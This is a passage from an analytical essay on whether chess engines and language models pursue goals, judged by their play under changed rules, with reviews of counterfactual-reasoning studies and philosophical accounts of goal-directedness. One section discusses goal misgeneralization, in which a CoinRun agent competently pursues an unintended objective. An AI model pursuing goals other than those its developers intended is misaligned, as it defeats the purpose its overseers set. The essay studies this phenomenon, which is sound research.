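The network's play worsened most in Horde, though its moves were still mostly legal. In terms of the six steps, it could not notice the rule change, because its input describes the position, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights, but not the winning condition. The later version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the network's reasoning about rules as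 robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited. Neither description settles whether the network pursues a win in ordinary chess.

### Why Stockfish could not enter the Horde tournament

Ordinary Stockfish could not play Horde at all, even badly, because it is built to seek checkmate and has no instruction to treat the capture of White's last piece as a win. One can debate whether its goal is therefore checkmate rather than winning, but its search certainly aims at something.

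The copying network could play Horde because it needs only a position to produce a move, and it beat Fairy-Stockfish in some games. An observer who treated failure at Horde as a sign of having no goal would therefore wrongly conclude that Stockfish, which chooses moves by their expected outcomes, has no goal, and that the network, which learned only to copy single moves, is more likely to have one.

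The network won 76 of its 500 games against the five versions of Fairy-Stockfish, or 15%, which matches its tournament score. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of its 250 as Black, but the 76 is evidently the total for both colours. Their table of results shows that the five versions won 48, 48, 39, 41 and 29 games as White against the network, or 205 in total. There were no draws, so the network won the other 45 games as Black, which with its 31 wins as White makes 76.

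This correction weakens one of the researchers' conclusions. They observe that the network did better as Black, with a new objective, than as White, with the usual objective and an army of pawns. The corrected difference is 18% to 12%, rather than 30% to 12%. Every version of Fairy-Stockfish also won more often as Black, so Black may have had the easier side. The researchers also suggest that the network learned that capturing pieces is advantageous. But it had no training on Horde, and capturing undefended pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so its wins as Black could come from an old habit that happened to suit the new objective.

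Fairy-Stockfish took the first five places. It is the same kind of program as Stockfish with the Horde rules added, so Stockfish's problem had been a rule missing from its code. Even with the right rules, Fairy-Stockfish lost 73% of its Horde games at its weakest level. It was still searching for a win, but the lower skill settings add noise to the search, which spoils many of its choices. In the standard tournament, three weakened versions of Stockfish also finished below the network that had learned by copying Stockfish.

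### Practice and thinking time

People often improve with practice, but sometimes largely by replacing one habit with another. In an experiment that Bilalić and colleagues describe, Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 chess players four problems with a smothered mate, then one that also had two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 missed both. Half the players then practised problems that used one of the shorter solutions, and half practised the other. When the earlier problem came back, the players in each group used the shorter solution they had practised and missed the other one. This weakens the argument that only people have shown a goal because they adapt, given enough time, while machines go on making the same mistakes.

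Practice can also improve calculation. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of human search to people's choices in a complex board game and found that more expert players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile devices. But the benefits of practice can be very narrow. Kilov cites a study in which beginners practised Tetris, a video game that involves rotating falling shapes, for 12 hours. They got better at mentally rotating shapes like those in the game, but their general spatial ability did not improve. The people in Guo and colleagues' experiments mostly made better decisions with practice but still rarely won. A person who wants to win may therefore need a long time to adapt to a variant, and an observer who watches only a few games may see no progress.

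Thinking time can also help. Barthelemy found that people spend longer on their moves when the opening is more complex by his measure. But a longer search helps only if it leads to the right move, and in the smothered-mate experiment the strongest players found that move in seconds.

Some engines also evaluate positions better when given more time. When Barthelemy had Stockfish evaluate the Chess960 starting positions with a shallow search of depth 10, it gave White an advantage of 5.89 pawns in one of them, which is more than the usual value of a rook. At depth 15, the largest advantage for White in any position was about 1.16 pawns, and at depth 30 it was 0.81. The program's aim was the same throughout, but the shallow search badly misjudged some unfamiliar positions, and searching deeper corrected most of the error.

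The copying network cannot spend longer on a difficult position, because it makes one pass through the same calculation for every move. It also sees only the current board, not the earlier moves, so it often lets a position occur three times, which allows a draw. On Lichess, 41% of its fastest standard games ended in draws. The network also doesn't change between games, so it could not learn from the 50 games of Horde it played there. A person who forgot each game as soon as it ended would have the same problem, however much they wanted to win.

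## What rule-variant experiments on language models measured

A language model can read a new rule in its instructions and answer questions about it, so an experimenter can check whether it noticed the change, the first of the six steps, before looking at what it does next. The network trained to copy Stockfish could not detect that Horde has different rules, because its input had no place for a rule.

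### Default worlds, counterfactual worlds and the comprehension check

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared how four language models of the time (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2) performed tasks under usual and changed conditions. They describe a task as a function that turns inputs into outputs under a set of conditions, which they call a world. The *default world* contains the conditions behind most examples in a model's training text, such as counting in tens. A *counterfactual world* changes one of these conditions. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. The procedure for adding stays the same, so a model that has learned it should do about equally well in both worlds, while a model that relies on the usual conditions should do worse in the counterfactual world.

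A model might also do worse because it misread or ignored the new condition. To control for this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, a simple question that tests whether the model has understood the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The correct answer for 18, for example, is 20.

They tried 11 kinds of task. These are GPT-4's results on four of them, as percentages of correct answers, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

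| Task and change | Default | Counterfactual | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule changed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

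Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops in the chess starting position and asked GPT-4 whether four-move openings were legal from there. As a comprehension check, they also asked where the knights and bishops started, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Yet its accuracy on the openings fell to 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4 evidently took some account of the swap rather than just following a script, but its answers were little better than guesses. Every opening in the test was legal from one of the two starting positions and illegal from the other. If GPT-4 had gone on judging by the ordinary position with its usual accuracy, it would have been right about the swapped position only 12.2% of the time. Naming the starting squares only requires understanding the instruction. Judging an opening also requires following each piece from an unfamiliar square,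 so a model can pass the check on starting squares and still fail to track the position.

The result has almost no bearing on goals, because GPT-4 only judged whether moves generated by a program were legal and never chose a move to win. The SET task is closer to play, since GPT-4 had to pick a card, but it had no opponent and no game to win. GPT-4's largest fall in the table, about 60 percentage points, was in addition. Addition has no winner, so a fall this large can have causes other than the lack of a wish to win.

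Wu and colleagues give their own reasons for caution. They wanted both versions of each task to be equally hard, but this was not always possible, and they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. For example, addition in base 11 uses one more digit symbol than in base 10, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, they add that they expect people would do worse in unfamiliar conditions if they had to answer quickly, but not necessarily if they had ample time to reason and revise. They concede that it is debatable whether their set-up gave the models enough room to do the same.

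One of Wu and colleagues' follow-up experiments supports this concern. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They stress that this was still below its 99.9% accuracy in base 10. But the examples removed most of the drop, so much of it must have come from lacking something that a few demonstrations could supply.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions under the same rules

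Pleiss and colleagues kept the standard rules of chess and varied how familiar the positions were. They used 500 familiar, 500 intermediate and 500 novel positions. The familiar ones came from openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate ones, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and kept the position if it was not in the database. For the novel ones, the program placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, allowing only legal positions. The researchers asked each model for the best move and told it that an illegal move would count as a failure.

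The average centipawn loss rose steeply in every case:

| Model and setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

(Four of the six figures for GPT-5 follow by arithmetic from the averages and percentage reductions that the researchers report.)

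Most of the loss in novel positions came from illegal moves, each of which counts as a loss of 1,000. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in novel ones, and Claude's from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's figure is partly due to a 1,024-token limit on its answers. In 200 of the 500 novel positions, it started to reason in prose, against the instructions, and ran out of room. Without the truncated answers, its share is 54.3%. Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their most robust evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and checking a move against them is a limited task. They are more cautious about move quality, since unfamiliar positions may also be harder and the study had no human players for comparison.

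Some of these models did worse than an indifferent player who knew the rules would have done. In both the intermediate and the novel positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a higher average loss than the experiment's baseline program, which picked legal moves at random. Those losses cannot measure how little GPT-5 cared, because a player with no aim could have avoided most of them by staying within the rules. In one novel position where White was in check, GPT-5 lost track of a basic fact about the board and proposed a knight capture that would have given check to Black but left White's own king under attack.

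Moderate reasoning effort reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in novel ones. The model used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per novel one. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage improvement by the number of tokens and get 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions but only 3.8% in novel ones. They conclude that this kind of reasoning mainly amplifies what the model has memorised.

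That conclusion depends on measuring improvement in percentages. In centipawns, 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by about 12 in familiar positions, 36 in intermediate ones and 32 in novel ones, so reasoning helped more where memory helped less. The researchers prefer percentages because the starting levels are so different, which is reasonable, but a model that starts with a loss of 51 has little room to improve. On either measure, the same model with the same instruction played much better when it could reason for longer. A low score at the minimal setting is therefore a poor guide to what the model was trying to do. Training may have rewarded longer reasoning on hard problems, so the extra tokens in novel positions are not necessarily a sign of effort.

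### Naming the winner when the rule is reversed

A player in a game with a reversed aim must first be able to recognise a win. Alam (2026) tested this in *Beyond Perception Errors* with 14 models that read both pictures and text. The models saw finished boards from noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, with 300 boards for each game and no draws. They were given either the usual rule or its reverse (in reversed Reversi, for example, the player with fewer pieces wins) and had to name either the winner or the loser.

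On average, the models answered 67.1% of the questions correctly under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Thirteen of the 14 models did worse under the reversed rules, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 66.8% to 71.7%. The boards were identical in both conditions, so the models' ability to read them cannot explain the difference.

Alam then changed only the words for the outcome. In one version, the prompt called the two players' results KAP and POM instead of winning and losing. In another, it used the same tags but added that KAP was the favourable outcome and POM the unfavourable one. Alam also ran each version with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

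| Words for the outcome | Usual rule | Reversed rule | Usual rule, with reasoning | Reversed rule, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| KAP and POM | 65.4 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| KAP and POM, explained as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2 | 53.5 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

With meaningless tags, the models applied the reversed rule almost as well as the usual one. When one tag meant something good and the other something bad, most of the gap between the two rules returned. The models could evidently read the board and follow the instruction, but they had trouble applying the word "winner" to the player with fewer pieces. Alam calls this *semantic fixation*, after the Einstellung effect that stopped chess masters from seeing the shorter mate.

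Some of the weaker models followed the old rule almost completely. A model that ignored the reversal would get a reversed game right exactly when it got the ordinary one wrong. The small model Molmo2-4B scored 63.3% under the usual rules, so it would have scored 36.7% on the reversed games by ignoring the reversal. It actually scored 34.1%. The average model scored well above the 32.9% it would have got by ignoring the reversal, which suggests that it applied the new rule some of the time. Further training could also produce this rigidity. When Alam trained models on one version of the rules, they improved at that version and got worse at the other, while training on both versions improved performance on both.

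These models only judged finished games, so their answers do not show whether they would try to win. The answers do suggest how a player could pursue one goal and appear to pursue the opposite. If a model that makes this mistake used the same judgement to play reversed noughts and crosses, it would try to get three in a row, which loses the game. An observer who assumed it understood the rule might think it was trying to lose.

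### The same game in another language

A change of language leaves the rules, the board and the winning condition as they were. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had each of three small open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3) play against itself, with one side reading the game in one language and the other side in another. They used eight languages and six games, and each pair of languages met in both seating orders, 400 games each way. They scored a language by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games:

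margin = (W − L) / N.

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. The average gap between a model's best and worst language was 0.46. The gap would be close to 0 if language made no difference to play, and the largest possible gap is 2. It was widest in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, at 1.07, and narrowest in a simple form of poker, at 0.13.

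When Gemma played noughts and crosses with the game presented in German, its average margin against the other languages was −0.22, meaning it lost 22 more games in every hundred than it won. In English, the margin was +0.25. Cheng and colleagues then kept the game in German but had Gemma reason in English. Its margin rose to +0.20, so changing only the language of reasoning recovered 89% of the difference. In Simple Tak, a game about building a connected path across the board, the same change recovered 61%.

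In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a known formula gives the best move in every position. Qwen and Ministral mentioned this strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew than in other languages, and they also won less. Most of their mentions in Arabic and Hebrew games came from the few games in which the model switched to a Latin script partway through its reasoning, so the models had learned the strategy but seldom produced it in these two languages.

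The experiment does not rule out that the results reflect a goal that is strong in English and weak in German, since language might change what a model is disposed to do as well as what it can do. Qwen's rate of bluffing with the weakest card more than doubled between some languages. But the first player in this form of poker has a range of equally good bluffing rates, so a difference in bluffing does not necessarily mean a difference in aim. Some defeats in Arabic and Hebrew also have a more direct explanation, because in the game records the models often mistook rows of squares for winning lines. The experiments used models with about four billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

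### Atomic chess positions where habit and rule collide

Unlike these experiments, Ryan Co and Karthik Konuganti's 2026 work had models choose moves under a changed rule of chess. They described it in four closely related papers. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, they tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions from Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. They selected positions where the best move in ordinary chess was a severe blunder in atomic chess. The models chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules, and the researchers measured how much each move reduced the probability of winning.

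The average loss was between 2.1 and 4.6 times as high under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. A hypothetical model that lost 4 percentage points per move in ordinary chess would have lost between about 8 and 18 in atomic chess. Pairing the positions makes the board equally familiar in both conditions, which removes one difficulty that Pleiss and colleagues faced. But a single capture can end an atomic game, so even a random player might lose more per move under atomic rules. Dividing each loss by a random player's loss under the same rules, as Pleiss and colleagues did for their three kinds of position, would show how much of the ratio comes from the game itself.

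The choice of positions matters even more. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti treat the degree of conflict between ordinary and atomic chess as a variable that an experimenter can control. The effect of this conflict was hidden in positions chosen without regard to it, because a good move in ordinary chess is often good enough in atomic chess. A player with only habits from ordinary chess can therefore appear to have adapted.

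Changing the rules can also make a previously helpful feature of a position harmful. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan built artificial players that gave different weights to 11 such features and had them compete in seven chess variants. They measured how much each feature contributed to success across the possible combinations. Six of the 11 features changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse in some variants, and the most important feature was different in five of the seven.

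Co and Konuganti's ratios therefore describe play in the worst conditions for a player who learned ordinary chess. This selection pushes the probability that an agent with the goal would play worse towards 1, so the drop is very weak evidence about whether the agent has the goal. The models' behavior when the researchers varied the conditions is more informative.

More reasoning effort reduced the losses under atomic rules but did not bring them down to the level of ordinary chess. This fits a player that calculates too little, though the remaining gap could have other causes. When the researchers removed the explanation of the atomic rule from the prompt, performance collapsed. This was almost inevitable, because a model that does not know about explosions will look for the best ordinary move, and the researchers had made sure that this move was a blunder. But the comparison shows that the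 explanation helped the models avoid many blunders, so models that had it were not simply playing ordinary chess.

This does not show why the rule helped. The models may have used it to look for winning moves, or to produce the kind of move that usually appears in records of atomic games without trying to win.

### Moves that a model refutes and then plays

In some positions, a model correctly worked out in its written reasoning that a move was bad under atomic rules and then chose that move. Co and Konuganti report in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* that this happened even though the prompt stated the rule in full, and that the model itself submitted the refuted move through a software tool. They call this *unpropagated refutation* because the model's refutation of the move does not change its choice. In the opening with the knight on f3, it would mean explaining why the pawn move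 to d5 loses and then playing it.

Neither ignorance of the rule nor a failure to see the consequences can explain such a move. Before interpreting it, an observer should use an atomic chess engine to check whether the model had a better move. If every legal move loses, playing a refuted one is not a mistake. If a better move was available, the finding has at least three possible interpretations.

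In a failed integration, the model judges one move correctly but doesn't use that judgment when comparing moves. It may examine several other candidates over thousands of words, lose track of the judgment, and return to the first move as if it had never examined it. Co and Konuganti lean towards this explanation in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, writing that the models can partly use an explicit rule but often fail to integrate its effects into the choice of a move. Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked GPT-4 for an upside-down picture of a house with a line above it. GPT-4 understood the instruction but applied it only to the line, which it put in the right place, and left the house upright.

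One possible explanation is that habit overrides judgement. The model still judges correctly when it chooses a move, but it is too strongly drawn to the move that would be best in ordinary chess. Co and Konuganti use the term "policy-level memorization", which means that the model has memorised a way of choosing moves and not just particular texts. Their selection of positions makes this explanation plausible, because the refuted move will often be the best move in ordinary chess. A person can make the same kind of error by driving towards the old office on the first day of a new job.

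On one reading, no goal controls the model's moves. The model writes commentary that sounds like a strong player's analysis, then makes a move that looks like a strong player's move, but it doesn't use its analysis of how to win to choose that move. The refutation and the blunder therefore don't conflict. The model wouldn't be trying to win in ordinary chess either, but its moves there would be good enough to hide this.

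The pattern alone is not enough to tell which reading is right, partly because it includes only failures. Co and Konuganti identify it as the main way the models failed to combine the rule with their choice of move, but it may still be rare compared with cases where a model refutes a move and then avoids it. If a model refutes a hundred moves and plays four of them, its judgement nearly always guides its choices. If it plays forty, and would have played about forty without the refutation, then refuting a move has very little effect on whether the model plays it.

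An experiment could separate the three readings by editing the model's reasoning before it moves. The experimenter would take a candidate move and insert either a refutation or an approval of it. The candidate would be attractive by the standards of ordinary chess in half the positions and unremarkable in the other half. The verdict would come either early in a long analysis or in the last line before the choice. Each reading predicts a different pattern:

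| Reading | Effect of the verdict on the choice | Where the model still plays refuted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Failed integration | Weak when the verdict comes early, strong when it comes last | After long analyses, whether or not the move is attractive in ordinary chess |
| Habit overriding judgement | Strong for unremarkable moves, weak for attractive ones | Where ordinary chess recommends the move, even straight after the refutation |
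| No aim in control | None or almost none | Wherever it would have played the move anyway |

Both readings could also be partly right. A model might lose track of early verdicts and also fall back on habit, in which case its play would depend on both where the verdict appeared and how attractive the move was. The model that walked into a wall it had correctly reported does not settle the question, because a model can report a wall correctly without basing its move on that report.

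A strong effect of the verdict would not prove that the model wants to win, because the model might only be keeping its answer consistent with the text before it. To test whether it wants to win, the experimenter would have to change what counts as winning and see whether the model's choices change too, as in games with altered payoffs. Measuring the verdict's effect would still be worth doing first, because if a model's verdicts don't affect its moves, it is not using them to pursue anything.

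### Tests on more recent models

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already have successors, and developers can prepare their models for a variant once it is public. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (July 2026), a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this by keeping its game secret. It consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. The model reads the position as text and submits a move. An illegal move counts as wrong, while an answer that contains no move in a valid form goes into a separate category, which helps to distinguish a bad choice from a formatting failure.

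Epoch AI runs a similar test on ordinary chess, *Chess Puzzles*, with 100 new positions that appear nowhere else. A model that did well there and badly on the secret game would show a drop in capability, but the drop would be harder to interpret than one in atomic chess, because the two tests use different positions and one set may be more difficult. Epoch AI also withholds the secret game's prompts, example positions and transcripts. This protects the test, but it means outsiders cannot look for refuted moves or other clues to what a model was trying to do.

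Epoch AI tested somewhat newer models on an entirely unfamiliar game, the card game Earthborne Rangers. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map. The models played part of the game up to 30 times and could take notes between playthroughs. An expert human scores 20 out of 21. All three models stayed far below that and did not improve with practice, much like the agents that Guo and colleagues tracked in Othello6 and CircleCat.

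The instructions in this test set an explicit goal of getting the highest possible score in the last 20% of the playthroughs (the last six of 30). An agent that pursued this goal skilfully would use the early playthroughs to experiment, even if that lowered its scores at the time. An agent that tried to do well in every playthrough would experiment less and might therefore learn less. Both would be trying to score, but only the first would be pursuing the goal it was given. Either agent could get low scores throughout without improving.

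## Which goal is being tested, and whether adapting is part of having it

Two strong chess players can have different goals. One may want to win, while the other wants checkmate for its own sake. Since checkmate wins the game in ordinary chess, their play may never reveal this difference. Changing the rules so that checkmate no longer wins can reveal it. An agent that loses under the new rules may be skillfully pursuing a goal other than winning.

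### Three goals in one chess position

Three equally skilful agents could have different goals. One wants to win under whatever rules are in force. Another always wants checkmate, whatever that is worth under the rules. The third aims only to choose the move that a strong player of ordinary chess would choose.

Each agent plays White in a simple endgame. White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on d5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Moving the rook to a8 gives checkmate because the rook controls Black's back row, Black's own pawns block the other escape squares, and the knight can't capture or block the rook. All three agents play this move.

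Suppose that a player who gives checkmate loses. The agent that wants to win makes a different move, such as pushing a pawn. The agent that wants checkmate gives it by moving its rook to a8 and loses, and so does the agent that plays as usual. Changing only the winning condition will rarely separate the last two agents, because strong players of ordinary chess also aim at checkmate and the pieces still move as before.

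Changing how pieces move can help distinguish an agent that wants checkmate from one that plays as usual. Suppose checkmate still wins, but knights move like bishops and bishops like knights. If the rook goes to a8, Black's knight can capture it diagonally from d5. An agent that wants checkmate will look for another way, perhaps by moving the rook to d1 to attack the knight, while an agent that plays as usual will go to a8 and lose the rook.

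| Goal | Ordinary chess | Giving checkmate loses | Knights and bishops exchange moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win under the rules in force | Rook to a8 | Another move | Another move |
| To give checkmate | Rook to a8 | Rook to a8 | Another move |
| To play as usual | Rook to a8 | Rook to a8 | Rook to a8 |

The table assumes that all three agents have passed a comprehension check on the new rule.

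Explaining the rule again would not help the agent that wants checkmate. It could describe the rule perfectly, predict that it was about to lose, and give checkmate anyway. An observer would be right to conclude that it did not want to win under the new rules, but wrong to conclude that it had no goal or had never pursued one in its ordinary games. Stockfish is a real program of roughly this kind, and its search for checkmate kept it out of the Horde tournament.

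### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a well-known example of an agent that kept its skills when conditions changed but turned out to have a different goal from the intended one. The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

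Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. In CoinRun, they counted a run as a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level.

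They also give a formal test. Let τ be the agent's path through the environment. The test compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The test for goal misgeneralization compares the probability of a path under two hypotheses. Under the agent hypothesis, an agent is pursuing some objective R, and the probability is averaged over possible objectives with weights η_agt. Under the device hypothesis, the path comes from a "device" d, a fixed way of choosing actions with no objective, and the probability is averaged over possible devices. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low but the paths are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis.

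Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a small grid. One program reliably went to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. The test gave this program a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another program had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, and the test gave it a probability of only 0.07.

That low figure is reasonable for a program that moves at random, but less so for a clumsy agent that was trying to reach the goal. A popular choice for p_agt, which Langosco and colleagues mention, makes a path exponentially more probable the more reward it collects. An agent that tries hard and collects almost nothing then looks much less like an agent with that objective. The test can recognise competent pursuit of an unintended goal, but a low score may come from weak skill or from having no goal. Similarly, if a CoinRun agent dies in the first pit,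 nobody can tell whether it was heading for the coin.

It is also debatable whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. This is strong evidence that the agent was not aiming for the wall, but it does not show that the agent expected anything to come of moving right. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behaviour that looks optimised for something, and say that their experiments do not show whether the network itself carries out an optimisation process.

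The agent may not have ignored the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found a similar small advantage in its own standard agent, but suggested that this agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When the researchers looked at this agent's behaviour, they saw it run straight past the coin.

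Training can leave the content of a goal undecided even when it succeeds completely. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Until then, its behaviour had been equally consistent with looking for something yellow and looking for a line. Similarly, a player's behaviour over years of ordinary chess can be consistent both with the goal of winning and with the goal of giving checkmate.

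### Plasticity and persistence

Someone who thinks that failing under changed rules shows an agent has no goal can reply that adapting is part of having a goal, not a product of goals and skill. On this view, something that does not adjust when circumstances change was never pursuing a goal, so the first premise needs no condition about the six steps.

From the 1940s onwards, philosophers and engineers looked for a description of goals that would fit both falcons and heat-seeking missiles. They relied on two properties, which Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so stays on course. A falcon flies towards its prey from anywhere in a field, and changes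 direction when the prey moves. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes a system that has both properties but no mind. When a mammal drinks or perspires, its kidneys and muscles adjust how much water they remove from the blood or release into it, which keeps the blood at about 90% water.

These accounts require adaptation only within limits, so failure in one variant does not show that a player has no goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, one of their main proponents, included this restriction in his definition of persistence. Shivering, for example, helps to keep the human body at 37°C, but cannot do so for long in an icy sea. A drowning sailor's falling temperature does not show that the body never regulated it. Similarly, a player who copes with every opening in ordinary chess but not with exploding pieces may have met a disturbance outside the range in which adaptation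 is required. The accounts do not specify how wide that range must be, so an observer has to decide this before the failure can count as evidence.

Whether an agent is persistent also depends on which outcome is meant. An agent that persistently seeks checkmate will keep seeking it after the rules change so that delivering checkmate loses the game, and it will lose because it persisted. That loss counts against its persistence only if the outcome in question is winning under the current rules.

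Proponents treated a goal as something a system has now because of its internal organisation, so the compensating changes must come from the system as it is. If a chess program would master the variant only after its developers retrained it, that does not make the current program persistent.

### Goals that nobody reaches

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a more basic problem in 1963, which Tugby discusses at length. If observers attribute a goal to a system because they have seen similar systems reach it, they cannot account for goals that are rarely or never reached. A machine that overshoots its target every time may still be aiming at it, so even constant failure does not show that a system has no goal.

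If an agent can have a goal without achieving it, it is harder to tell which goal it has. Scheffler imagines a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits many other goals, so an observer needs some way to choose between them.

An obvious answer is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. Gerd Sommerhoff had already defined adaptation in these counterfactual terms in 1950, and Nagel used similar language. On this view, adaptation depends on what a system would do across a range of possible cases, whether or not they occur. A rule variant can be seen as a test of one of these cases.

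Tugby describes several ways the experiment can give the wrong answer. The cat may want the mouse but lose interest if its owner produces some salmon just as the mouse appears. Someone may have the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would fail because he would pull a muscle at once. A bird of prey may aim to kill but regularly only wound, so that wounding looks like its goal. The weightlifter is the closest to a player who does far worse in a variant of the game, because he has the goal but is physically unable to achieve it.

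A defender of the counterfactual account can add that the system would reach its goal if no obstacle got in the way. But a list of every possible obstacle would be endless, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents success, the account reduces to the trivial claim that the system would succeed unless something stopped it. Lack of skill must also count as an obstacle, because otherwise the account wrongly implies that the weightlifter lacks his goal. But if lack of skill counts, failure in the variant does not show that the goal is missing.

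Requiring only that the system would *try* is more promising. The cat must chase the mouse, but need not catch it. A drop in capability is then the wrong thing to measure, because an agent can try in a new way and still play terribly. The account also loses some of its original appeal, since its proponents wanted to explain goals without words like "try".

Adaptation is not sufficient for a goal either. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any direction after any small push, so it is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau examines six further conditions that might exclude such systems and finds that none of them works. He argues that a goal also requires value, and the marble's return to the bottom does nobody any good. He also points out that a defective system might be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. If those two properties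 were enough for a goal, a chess program that reliably blew up its own king in atomic chess would appear to have its own destruction as a goal.

### Dennett and the chess computer

Daniel Dennett avoids looking for such a definition by asking when it helps to treat something as having goals. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers a person playing against a chess computer too complicated to predict from its circuits or program. The person's best hope of predicting its move is to work out which move is most rational, given the computer's goals, its information and the rules. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. If it explains and predicts what the computer does, the computer is an intentional system, whether we call its goals "desires" or something more cautious.

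Dennett also expects some adaptation. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and someone moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step instead. But this change is very small and the mouse can see it, so the example does not suggest that a mouse must be able to open a combination lock to count as wanting food.

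When a prediction fails, Dennett notes, people first consider whether the system lacked some information or weighted its goals differently than they had assumed, before they doubt its rationality as a whole. Following this order, an observer who sees a chess system blunder into an explosion will ask whether it knows what explosions do, then whether it values checkmate or material more than winning. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the general method as starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances require. Failing at one variant is a reason to make such a revision, but it does not show that the system never had a goal.

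Dennett also does not expect the chess computer to be rational everywhere. In the 1971 paper he calls its rationality "pinched and artificial", because it is a machine for playing chess and nothing else. Its failure at another game would therefore be unsurprising, and the intentional stance would still be successful in predicting its ordinary chess.

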